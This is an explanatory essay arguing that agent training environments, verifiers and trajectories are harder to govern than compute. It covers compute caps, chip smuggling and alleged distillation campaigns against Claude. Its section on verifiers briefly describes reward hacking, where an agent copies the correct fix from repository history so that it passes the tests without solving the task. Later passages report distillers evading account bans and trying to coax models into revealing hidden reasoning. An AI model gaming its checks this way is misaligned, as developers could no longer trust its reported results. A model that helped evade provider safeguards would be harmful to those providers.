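# Why AI training environments and agent trajectories are harder to govern than computing power

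## What are task environments, verifiers and trajectories, and why would a compute cap miss them?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on software over many steps, opening files, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text (pre-training). Later, in post-training, they teach it to work as an agent, which requires somewhere to practise. A task environment is software built for this practice, with assignments and an automatic way of scoring them. Developers can then use the stored records of the model's work there, called trajectories, to train other models.

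People who want to keep AI from becoming too powerful have focused on the computing power ("compute") used in training, and several proposals would cap it by law. Compute comes from expensive chips that a handful of firms make, while environments and trajectories are files. How much that difference matters depends on what the files contain and how developers use them.

### A bug, an instruction and some tests

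An open-source library for handling dates might give 1 March as the day after 28 February 2028, although 2028 is a leap year. A user reports the bug, and a programmer fixes it and adds a test to keep it from coming back. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, keeps every earlier version of the library. Anyone who wants training material can restore the version from just before the fix, use the user's report as the task and use the programmer's tests as the check. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of three established ways to produce such material in bulk. The other two are planting new bugs in working code and having a model invent the whole task.

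The *environment* in this example is the rolled-back repository, together with an operating system and the tools for editing and running code. Engineers often deliver it as a container, a package that behaves the same way on any machine and can be reset to its starting state after each attempt. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) shows that a training system needs little information about what is inside an environment, because the same commands work for a word game and an office calendar. One command resets the environment. Another submits an action and returns what the agent can now see, a numerical reward and whether the episode is over.

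A *task* is one assignment within the environment. It has an instruction ("the library skips 29 February in leap years; fix it") and a *verifier*, or grader, which checks whether the model did the job. Barber and Denain distinguish tasks from environments this way in an early 2026 survey of the field for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, though they note that usage in the industry varies.

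For the date library, the verifier is a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) divides such tests into two groups. The first group, here the test for 29 February, fails on the buggy code and must pass after the repair. The second group passed before the repair and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise, so a model that fixes leap years but breaks the length of April gets 0.

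One attempt at the task is a *rollout*, and the stored record of it is a *trajectory*. Song and colleagues write it as

τ = ⟨I, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_K⟩

where I is the bug report, each a is an action (a passage of reasoning and a command) and each o is the observation that the environment returns. A trajectory for the date library might run as follows. The agent reads the report, lists the files, opens the one that deals with months, finds the number 28 where there should be a calculation, changes it, runs the tests, sees one fail, corrects the change and submits. The commercial product is much the same thing: Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, describes its trajectories as records of every action, state change and intermediate outcome.

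A faulty verifier rewards the wrong behaviour. In the example, the repository's history still contains the correct fix, so an agent can copy it without understanding anything about leap years. Song and colleagues disabled the commands that display that history for this reason. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to such tricks, known as "reward hacking", as their top quality criterion. The problem is common. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used one model to generate thousands of command-line tasks and a second to audit them. Before a repair step, the auditor judged 76.4% of the verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 10.9% of the tasks gave the answer away in their starting files.

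### Practice and imitation

Developers can use the date-library environment in two quite different ways to train a model.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the training system starts many copies of the environment, and the model attempts the same repair in each. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and a failing one 0.25 below it. In a common family of methods, the system uses these differences to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that choices from passing attempts become more likely and choices from failing attempts less likely. The system then starts the next batch of tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a single batch held 16 tasks with 64 attempts, or rollouts, at each, for a total of 1,024.

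If all 32 attempts fail, or all pass, there is no difference to learn from. Useful tasks therefore sit at the edge of what the model can already do. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Real bugs and sound tests don't guarantee that training will succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train a model with 14 billion weights on about 280 real bug-fixing tasks, and attributes half of the failure to the difficulty of the setup. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a better result with a model roughly twice that size. The team first removed tasks that were too hard or too easy for the model, and RL then raised the model's score on a multilingual bug-fixing benchmark from about 32% to a peak of 42%.

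In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), somebody stores a successful trajectory, such as one for the date library, and trains another model to reproduce it step by step. Song and colleagues had two existing models, the teachers, attempt many thousands of bug-fixing tasks, each between 3 and 12 times. They discarded the failures, the longest records and the tasks that the teachers always or never solved, which left some 12,500 trajectories. They then trained a third model, the student, to predict the teachers' reasoning and commands but not the environment's replies, since the student only has to learn what an agent does. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is a form of *distillation*.

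Trajectories are convenient because the student model never needs to interact with the environment, but they are a poorer resource than environments. Wu and colleagues point out that a trajectory is fixed and can be no better than the model that produced it, whereas a stronger model can attempt the same environment again, and a developer can set new and harder tasks in it. In their experiments, they rebuilt environments from old trajectories and had a strong model solve tasks in them. A student learned far more from the new solutions than from the old trajectories.

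Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, smaller AI laboratories and frontier laboratories, half in calls and half in writing. Their answers pointed to RL as the main use of environments. One start-up employee put demand for RL at perhaps 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking, in which a developer uses the same tasks only to measure a model. There is no comparable figure for SFT. One interviewee saw its use growing, especially for teaching models to mix reasoning with tool use, and a founder said that laboratories behind the frontier lean towards SFT because large RL systems are hard to build. Another founder found it hard to say how customers split their purchases between RL and producing model trajectories. These are impressions from people in the industry, several of whom sell environments, but they show that a supplier may not know how customers use its product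 after the sale.

### What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute may be used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early version, a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. A cap is stricter than a compute threshold, which only triggers duties such as registration.

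Caps appeal above all to advocates of a tool-only regime, meaning rules that allow narrow or non-autonomous AI but forbid general autonomous agents. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would permit "Tool AI" and rule out systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. It would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used when it was written, and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much lower training cap. Its draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10²² FLOP.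 Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stay legal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three figures.

Both proposals limit compute because what they want to control is hard to police directly. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate the amount of compute in advance, and an inspector can check it. Aguirre adds that limits on hardware are easier to enforce than limits on software, which costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. MIRI makes the same point, noting that most AI chips are NVIDIA designs that TSMC manufactures on machines from ASML, so a treaty can work through very few companies.

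Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and he doubts that anything but a very low cap would stop dangerous general systems. His plan therefore relies heavily on liability law to address autonomy. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for all harm, but those who could show that their system was "passive" would be exempt from the strictest rules. He defines a passive system as one that can do very little on its own even after "modest modification". He concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Agentic post-training is a modification of this kind, so whether a system counts as passive depends on how modest that training can be.

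### The same model in different environments

A compute cap limits the amount of computation, but much of what a model learns from that computation depends on its training environments. So two developers under the same cap can end up with models that differ widely in how well they act on their own.

Ivison and colleagues trained separate copies of one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the same RL recipe on 13 different sets of environments. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 8 tasks per step and 32 attempts per task. They then tested every copy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs. The untrained model solved 20.5% of the jobs. After training, scores ranged from 15.9% with the worst set of environments to 29.6% with the best, which was the team's own.

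The recipe was the same for every set, but compute was only roughly equal, because some sets led to longer attempts and one easy set needed up to seven times the minimum number of rollouts to fill a batch. The margins of error are between one and two points, so the ranking among the best few sets means little. The gap between the best and worst sets far exceeds those margins.

The size of a set did not determine the result either. SWE-Smith, with 59,000 tasks, gave 27.3%, and Endless Terminals, with 2,400, gave 28.4%. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) kept only the roughly 30% of the original Tmax environments that passed a quality filter, and trained the same base models on them with nearly the same setup. The gains were on average 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about twice as large on an easier version.

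Training a model to imitate trajectories can improve it just as much. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on some 15,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 24.3%. A competing set of 490,500 trajectories, 32 times as many, raised the same model to 27.4%, only three points higher.

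Most of this evidence concerns small models that started from a low base, and there is less of it for stronger models. *SETA* (2026) reports that RL on its environments more than tripled the score of an 8-billion-weight model, from 3.6% to 12%, while the much more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 40% to 43%, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points. A frontier model may well not gain from a new set of environments in the same proportion as a small one.

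Even so, this kind of training can use less compute than proposed caps allow. Ivison and colleagues trained on eight nodes of NVIDIA H100 chips, usually for one to two days. If each node had the usual eight chips and they all ran continuously at their rated speed, two days of training would use about 10²² FLOP. That is a tenth of what the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model, and a hundred-thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

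Both proposals address data to some extent. The MIRI draft counts RL as training, and above 10²² FLOP it requires developers to show inspectors all their training data and code and to use only approved techniques. Aguirre's accounting rules add to a run's total the compute used to prepare fine-tuning data and, for a distilled model, to train the teacher. But the total is the same whether the developer used that compute on good environments or useless ones, and neither text limits environments or trajectories as such.

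Whether any rule could govern task environments, verifiers and trajectories depends on how they compare with AI chips on four properties. An input is excludable if its owner or a regulator can keep others from using it, which is easier when it is also rivalrous, meaning that one party's use prevents anyone else's. It is countable if a law can set a limit in some unit and an inspector can check it, as with computation. Its supply is concentrated if a government can reach most of the market through a few producers. Its use is detectable if an outsider can establish, during training or afterwards, that a developer used it.

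## What makes AI chips governable, and where does that control fail?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that these four properties let governments control compute more easily than data, algorithms or talent. Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. In a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede that readers may suspect a bias towards AI developers, and they call that suspicion healthy. But the argument rests mostly on physical facts that outsiders can check.

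### Power, possession, counting and supply

Frontier AI training is easy to detect because it needs so much electricity and space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American households use. The data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and they need building permits and a large power supply. Satellite images will usually reveal these data centres but not what the chips are computing, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A developer might also build underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

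Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the power. The holder is either the developer or a cloud company that rents the chips out. Chips are also rivalrous, since a chip running one customer's training cannot run another's at the same time. Data owners can't cut off users this way once they have released the data.

Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers publish how fast each model runs. Together these give an estimate of how much training a cluster can do:

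C = N × p × u × t

Here C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the rated speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and t is the running time in seconds. For an H100, Sastry and colleagues use a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second and assume the chip reaches 30% of it. At those values, Amazon's 20,000 chips would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is 46 times the cap in the MIRI draft treaty, but less than a twentieth of Aguirre's cap.

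Finally, very few companies can make these chips. ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. In 2020, TSMC, which depends on those machines, had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use for AI, according to sources from 2021 and 2023. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the market today, but MIRI's more recent proposal relies on the same three companies. Newcomers can't catch up quickly, because extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

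Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

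These ratings are the team's judgements from February 2024, not measurements. They concern training data in general, much of which comes from the public internet. Specialist firms build many task environments to order, so the ratings for data may not apply to environments or trajectories, and each row needs a separate check.

### From a few factories to a legal limit

The properties matter most in combination. Because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, a government could count the chips as they leave the factory. Sastry and colleagues describe an international register in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then compare the register with the chips they find in data centres. If a factory left some chips out of the register, its purchases of manufacturing materials would reveal the omission. Building a secret factory near the state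 of the art would be extremely difficult.

With such a register, a regulator would know how many chips each company has and could use the formula above to calculate the most compute the company could have used. The regulator would need to find out how the company used its chips only if that maximum were above the cap. Cloud companies can help, since they bill by the chip-hour and know how much each customer has used. Network traffic is another clue, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

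The chain is only as reliable as the identification of each chip. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving every chip a unique physical identifier but leave open how to do so cheaply without damaging the chip. Recent smuggling cases show why identification matters.

### Smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the best available test of whether a government can keep chips away from someone. The largest known smuggling case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around NVIDIA chips. According to the indictment described in WTOP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers worth $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, and the conspirators allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of them to China.

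Alleged smugglers have also been accused of deceiving inspectors. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. A recording allegedly captured a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers that December, on the eve of a US Department of Commerce inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, while a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. An identifier built into the chip would be much harder to fake than a sticker, but inspectors would have to switch the machines on to check it.

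Most other cases are smaller. Fortune (2026) describes one in which 400 older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and another in which American officers stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing NVIDIA B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) notes that the accused include an NVIDIA manager, whose indictment is the first known of an NVIDIA employee for illegal exports.

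A common reply is that smugglers can't move enough chips to matter. The Wire China compares the roughly 7,000 chips one ring tried to obtain with the hundreds of thousands that leading AI companies needed at the time. This is a fair point about the frontier, although prosecutors' cases only include smugglers who got caught.

The reply is much weaker if the cap is low. Suppose the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case each held eight H100 chips, or nearly 17,000 in all. At 30% of their rated speed, the chips would take more than six years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than two and a half days to pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A regime with a low cap therefore has to track chips far more strictly than export officials have managed so far.

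### Changing export policy

Governments have also let chips through on purpose. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* describes repeated changes in American policy. Officials tightened the 2022 restrictions a year later, after NVIDIA designed chips that fell just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. President Trump later allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chip to China under licence. According to data from a congressional committee, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A licence doesn't prove that a shipment took place, but these licences cover many times more chips than all the smuggling cases above combined.

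Chinese companies could also use chips without importing any. For more than two years, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them out over the internet. The owners still controlled the chips, but they had no legal reason to refuse a Chinese customer. Resale creates a similar gap. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

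The United States moved to close these gaps in November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American. They also need one if the chips will go into any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

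The rule defines "significant" with a number, which makes it a working example of a legal limit on compute. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 that performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. It adds that Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would amount to part of a national register.

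It is too early to tell how well the new rule works. The record since 2022 suggests that governments can keep most advanced chips out of a country but aren't always willing to. A worldwide cap would depend on several governments holding to the same policy for years, including those whose companies would profit most from abandoning it. Sastry and colleagues add that shutting a country out gives it a reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeded, controlling the few companies on which the scheme depends would no longer be enough to limit that country's access to chips.

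### Doing more with less compute

Even a perfectly enforced cap becomes less effective over time. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and a dollar buys roughly twice as many operations every two to two and a half years. If the compute needed for some ability halved every year (an invented rate), a training run that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over three years.

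Heim and colleagues argue that how well chip controls work depends on whether a regulator cares about relative or absolute capability. Better algorithms help the leading developers too, so as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable systems will come from the few companies with the most chips. A government can regulate those companies through their chips.

This answer works well for a government that wants to monitor whoever is ahead, but poorly for a tool-only regime, which aims to keep a fixed level of ability and autonomy out of everyone's hands. A binding cap on compute also removes the condition the answer depends on. Once the leaders may not use more compute, they have to look for progress in algorithms, data and post-training, where developers with fewer chips can follow them. Regulators would then have to lower the cap repeatedly, and each reduction would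 cover more companies and more harmless research.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, discusses two ways to keep a compute limit current. Lawmakers could give a regulator the power to change the limit quickly. They could also define it in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But there is no agreed method for calculating effective compute, because the result depends on which measure of performance one chooses.

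### FLOP as a proxy for risk

Another objection is that the amount of compute is too weak an indicator of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Good evidence supports her. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task after less than 10²³ FLOP of training, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single GPU and $200.

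Post-training makes compute an even weaker proxy for capability. Pistillo and colleagues report that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. On that estimate, a model trained with exactly the compute MIRI's cap allows could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate covers post-training techniques generally, not RL environments in particular, but the agent training described earlier also happens at this stage.

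Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imprecise measure of risk, but defend it as a filter for choosing which models evaluators should test. Compute is easy to estimate in advance and correlates with general capability, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Buying 10²⁶ FLOP from a cloud provider would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. Lawmakers can also set separate thresholds for particular dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

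This defence works for thresholds and largely fails for caps. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, its developer has to file a report and run some tests, but a harmless model that crosses a cap is banned. A dangerous model below the cap is legal unless the law provides some other check, as the MIRI draft does with its inspections of smaller runs. People who want a cap therefore have to rely on Scher and colleagues' point that there is no better measure before training, and accept that the danger justifies banning some harmless models. That position is coherent, but it requires a much stronger belief in the danger than supporting a reporting rule does.

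### Training runs too small to notice

Developers might also avoid detection by splitting a training run between several modest data centres, which would be harder to spot than one enormous one. A single site is more efficient because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but Sastry and colleagues expect that better methods could reduce this traffic. However, they argue that a large run would still consume enormous resources wherever it took place. A chip register would also help because it would count the chips wherever they were housed, and the new American rule already adds together the compute of linked data centres.

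A small training run is hard to notice even at one site. The 750 H100s that the American rule allows, running at 30% of their rated speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 52 days. Their servers would draw a little under one megawatt, a small fraction of the load of Amazon's cluster. Satellites and electricity bills would therefore do little to help enforce a cap as low as MIRI's, and inspectors would have to rely on tracking the chips. Sastry and colleagues did not intend their argument to cover runs this small. They recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy and partly because regulation would burden ordinary users too much.

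Training a model to act as an agent can take far less compute than that. The eight servers that Ivison and colleagues used for each of their runs would draw only around 80 kilowatts. Chips therefore give governments strong control over frontier-scale training, because a developer needs tens of thousands of them from a few suppliers. Smuggling on the scale seen so far doesn't change that. But chips give governments much less control over someone who already has a capable model and wants to make it more autonomous.

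## Can anyone be kept from using an environment or a trajectory once it exists?

A task environment is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. If someone packages the faulty date library as a container file, a thousand teams can run copies of it at the same time, whereas a chip can train only one model at a time. Trajectories are also non-rivalrous, and an owner can't change that. An owner may still be able to keep other people from using an environment or trajectory, for example by storing the only copy on a locked computer.

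Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) draw this distinction for training data in general in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They call data non-rivalrous without qualification, but only "often" non-excludable. Both points also apply to environments and trajectories. Running an environment does take processors and memory, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that hosting and maintaining a dataset are rivalrous even though copying it is not. But a shortage of machines limits computing without making the file harder to copy.

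A government can take 1,000 chips out of use by confiscating them, but confiscating one copy of an environment does not take the environment out of use unless it was the last copy.

### Published, sold, hosted or kept in-house

An owner who has published an environment can no longer keep anyone from using it. The maintainers of OpenEnv, the open-source interface for environments, encourage publication. They explain on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog how to package an environment so that another developer can run it, and how to upload it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The publisher can delete the page later, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Hausenloy and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to track every copy of a dataset after a release or a leak.

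A seller who delivers the environment as a file relies on a contract to protect it. The contract can forbid the buyer to pass the file on, and the seller can sue a buyer who does. But the seller can't disable the file, and a third party who gets a leaked copy isn't bound by a contract they never signed.

Contracts are better at restraining the seller. According to Barber and Denain, vendors sell environments and tasks either to one customer exclusively or to several laboratories. Two founders of environment companies independently told them that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. Part of that premium replaces lost sales, since a vendor who could have found four customers must charge about four times as much to earn the same revenue. Still, the premium suggests that some laboratories will pay a lot to keep competitors from using a file that all of them could use at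 once. Their interest only partly overlaps with a regulator's, because they still want to train agents in the environment themselves, and a tool-only regime is meant to prevent such training by anyone.

The seller can also keep the file and run the environment on its own server. OpenEnv's design suits this arrangement because the environment runs as a server, and the customer's training system connects as a client to send it commands. Every action the model takes in training passes through that server, so the seller can log each call, charge by the episode and stop serving a customer who breaks the rules. These uses follow from the design, though the OpenEnv maintainers don't describe them.

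A training run would also be easy to notice in the seller's logs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used batches of 1,024 attempts. If each attempt took 50 actions (an illustrative figure), the server would receive more than 51,000 actions from a single batch.

Hosting an environment in this way resembles renting out a chip, but the customer takes more away. When a cloud company disconnects a customer, the customer keeps any model it has already trained but can't reuse the computation to train another. A customer of a hosted environment also keeps a trajectory for every attempt, because its client sent the actions and received the observations and rewards. The seller can cut off access, but it can't stop the customer from training further models on those records or giving copies to others. Once cut off, the customer can't attempt new tasks on the server, and it may never have seen the verifier's code.

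Hosting has a drawback for the buyer too, since the seller can see what the laboratory is teaching its model. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons laboratories build environments themselves, along with avoiding vendors' margins and using their own expertise, for instance in AI research. One founder reported "substantially more in-housing" recently.

An environment that never leaves the laboratory is the easiest to keep from others, because the laboratory decides which employees can open the file, but it can still be stolen. Hausenloy and colleagues note that data fits on a hard drive and can travel through encrypted or covert channels, which is one reason they propose security duties for whoever holds it. Sastry and colleagues rated training data "medium" for excludability, a rating that covers everything from a well-guarded environment, which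 may be nearly as excludable as a chip, to a published one, which isn't excludable at all.

### Trajectories from somebody else's model

A laboratory that keeps its environments private can still reveal much of what its model learned in them, because it sells access to the model. A coding agent's commands typically run on the customer's own computer, so the provider has to send them there. A customer who stores the assignment, the commands and the results has a trajectory, though perhaps without the model's full reasoning. Anyone with an account can do this, and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, doesn't require an account.

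Training one model on another's outputs is ordinary practice when the owner consents. The current dispute is about companies that allegedly do it without consent and under false names. The most detailed public account comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and doesn't sell access to them in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

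By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
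| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in June of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The Alibaba count overlaps in time with an earlier one, so the two can't be added together.

Someone with access to a strong model can use it to produce tasks, verifiers and environments as well as trajectories, and the companies allegedly did so. According to the February account, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against rubrics, which is a verifier's job, and some campaigns may have aimed to produce tens of thousands of tasks for RL. According to the September account, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct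 developers' working environments from stored transcripts.

### How good is the evidence?

Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls.

The American government backs the accusation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names five of the seven laboratories Anthropic accused and adds StepFun. The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

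Some of the advisory's details look careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the advisory itself dates R1 to early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The agencies later claimed that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

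China's Ministry of Commerce went further, saying that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard because many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). For example, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. The method is the same, but Moonshot publishes its weights, so nobody needs a false identity to use them. The ministry's point is therefore a poor reply to the charge of fraud, though a fair one to anyone who objects to distillation itself.

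None of the counts measures how much the companies gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely.

A rough calculation shows that a provider that wants to keep its trajectories to itself has to stop nearly all of the copying. In the experiment described earlier, some 15,000 trajectories were enough to improve Qwen3-32B greatly. If each trajectory took 100 exchanges (an assumption, since agents often need one exchange per step), the whole set would take 1.5 million. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so it could have collected that many in about half a day. Even if Anthropic had blocked 99% of the campaign's traffic, about 1.5 million exchanges would have got through. Many of the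 real exchanges served other purposes, though, and a stronger student would probably gain less.

### What the laboratories have done

Anthropic tries to identify distillers by looking for suspicious patterns of use, tracing groups of accounts to one organisation, checking identities and sharing warning signs with other companies. It also makes the outputs less useful to copy. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is poorer training material than the full text, and newer safeguards make it harder to trick the model into revealing the rest. But customers still have to receive the agent's commands, so distillers can copy those.

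These measures seem to work on the models they protect. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model that it judged less well defended. Fable's safeguards succeeded, but the least protected of several comparable models sets the overall level of protection. Anthropic has seen no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

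Determined companies have adapted quickly, however. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts.

A distiller can also get transcripts without contacting the provider at all, which is harder to prevent. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that resells access to American models to students, programmers and companies in China, at up to 90% below the official price. Resellers can afford this partly because they also sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's replies. Anthropic says that another of the seven laboratories, SenseTime, trained on transcripts it had bought from such vendors. The original conversations come from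 people doing ordinary work, so they may not look like distillation, and by the time a laboratory buys the logs, the provider has already answered the requests and can't block them.

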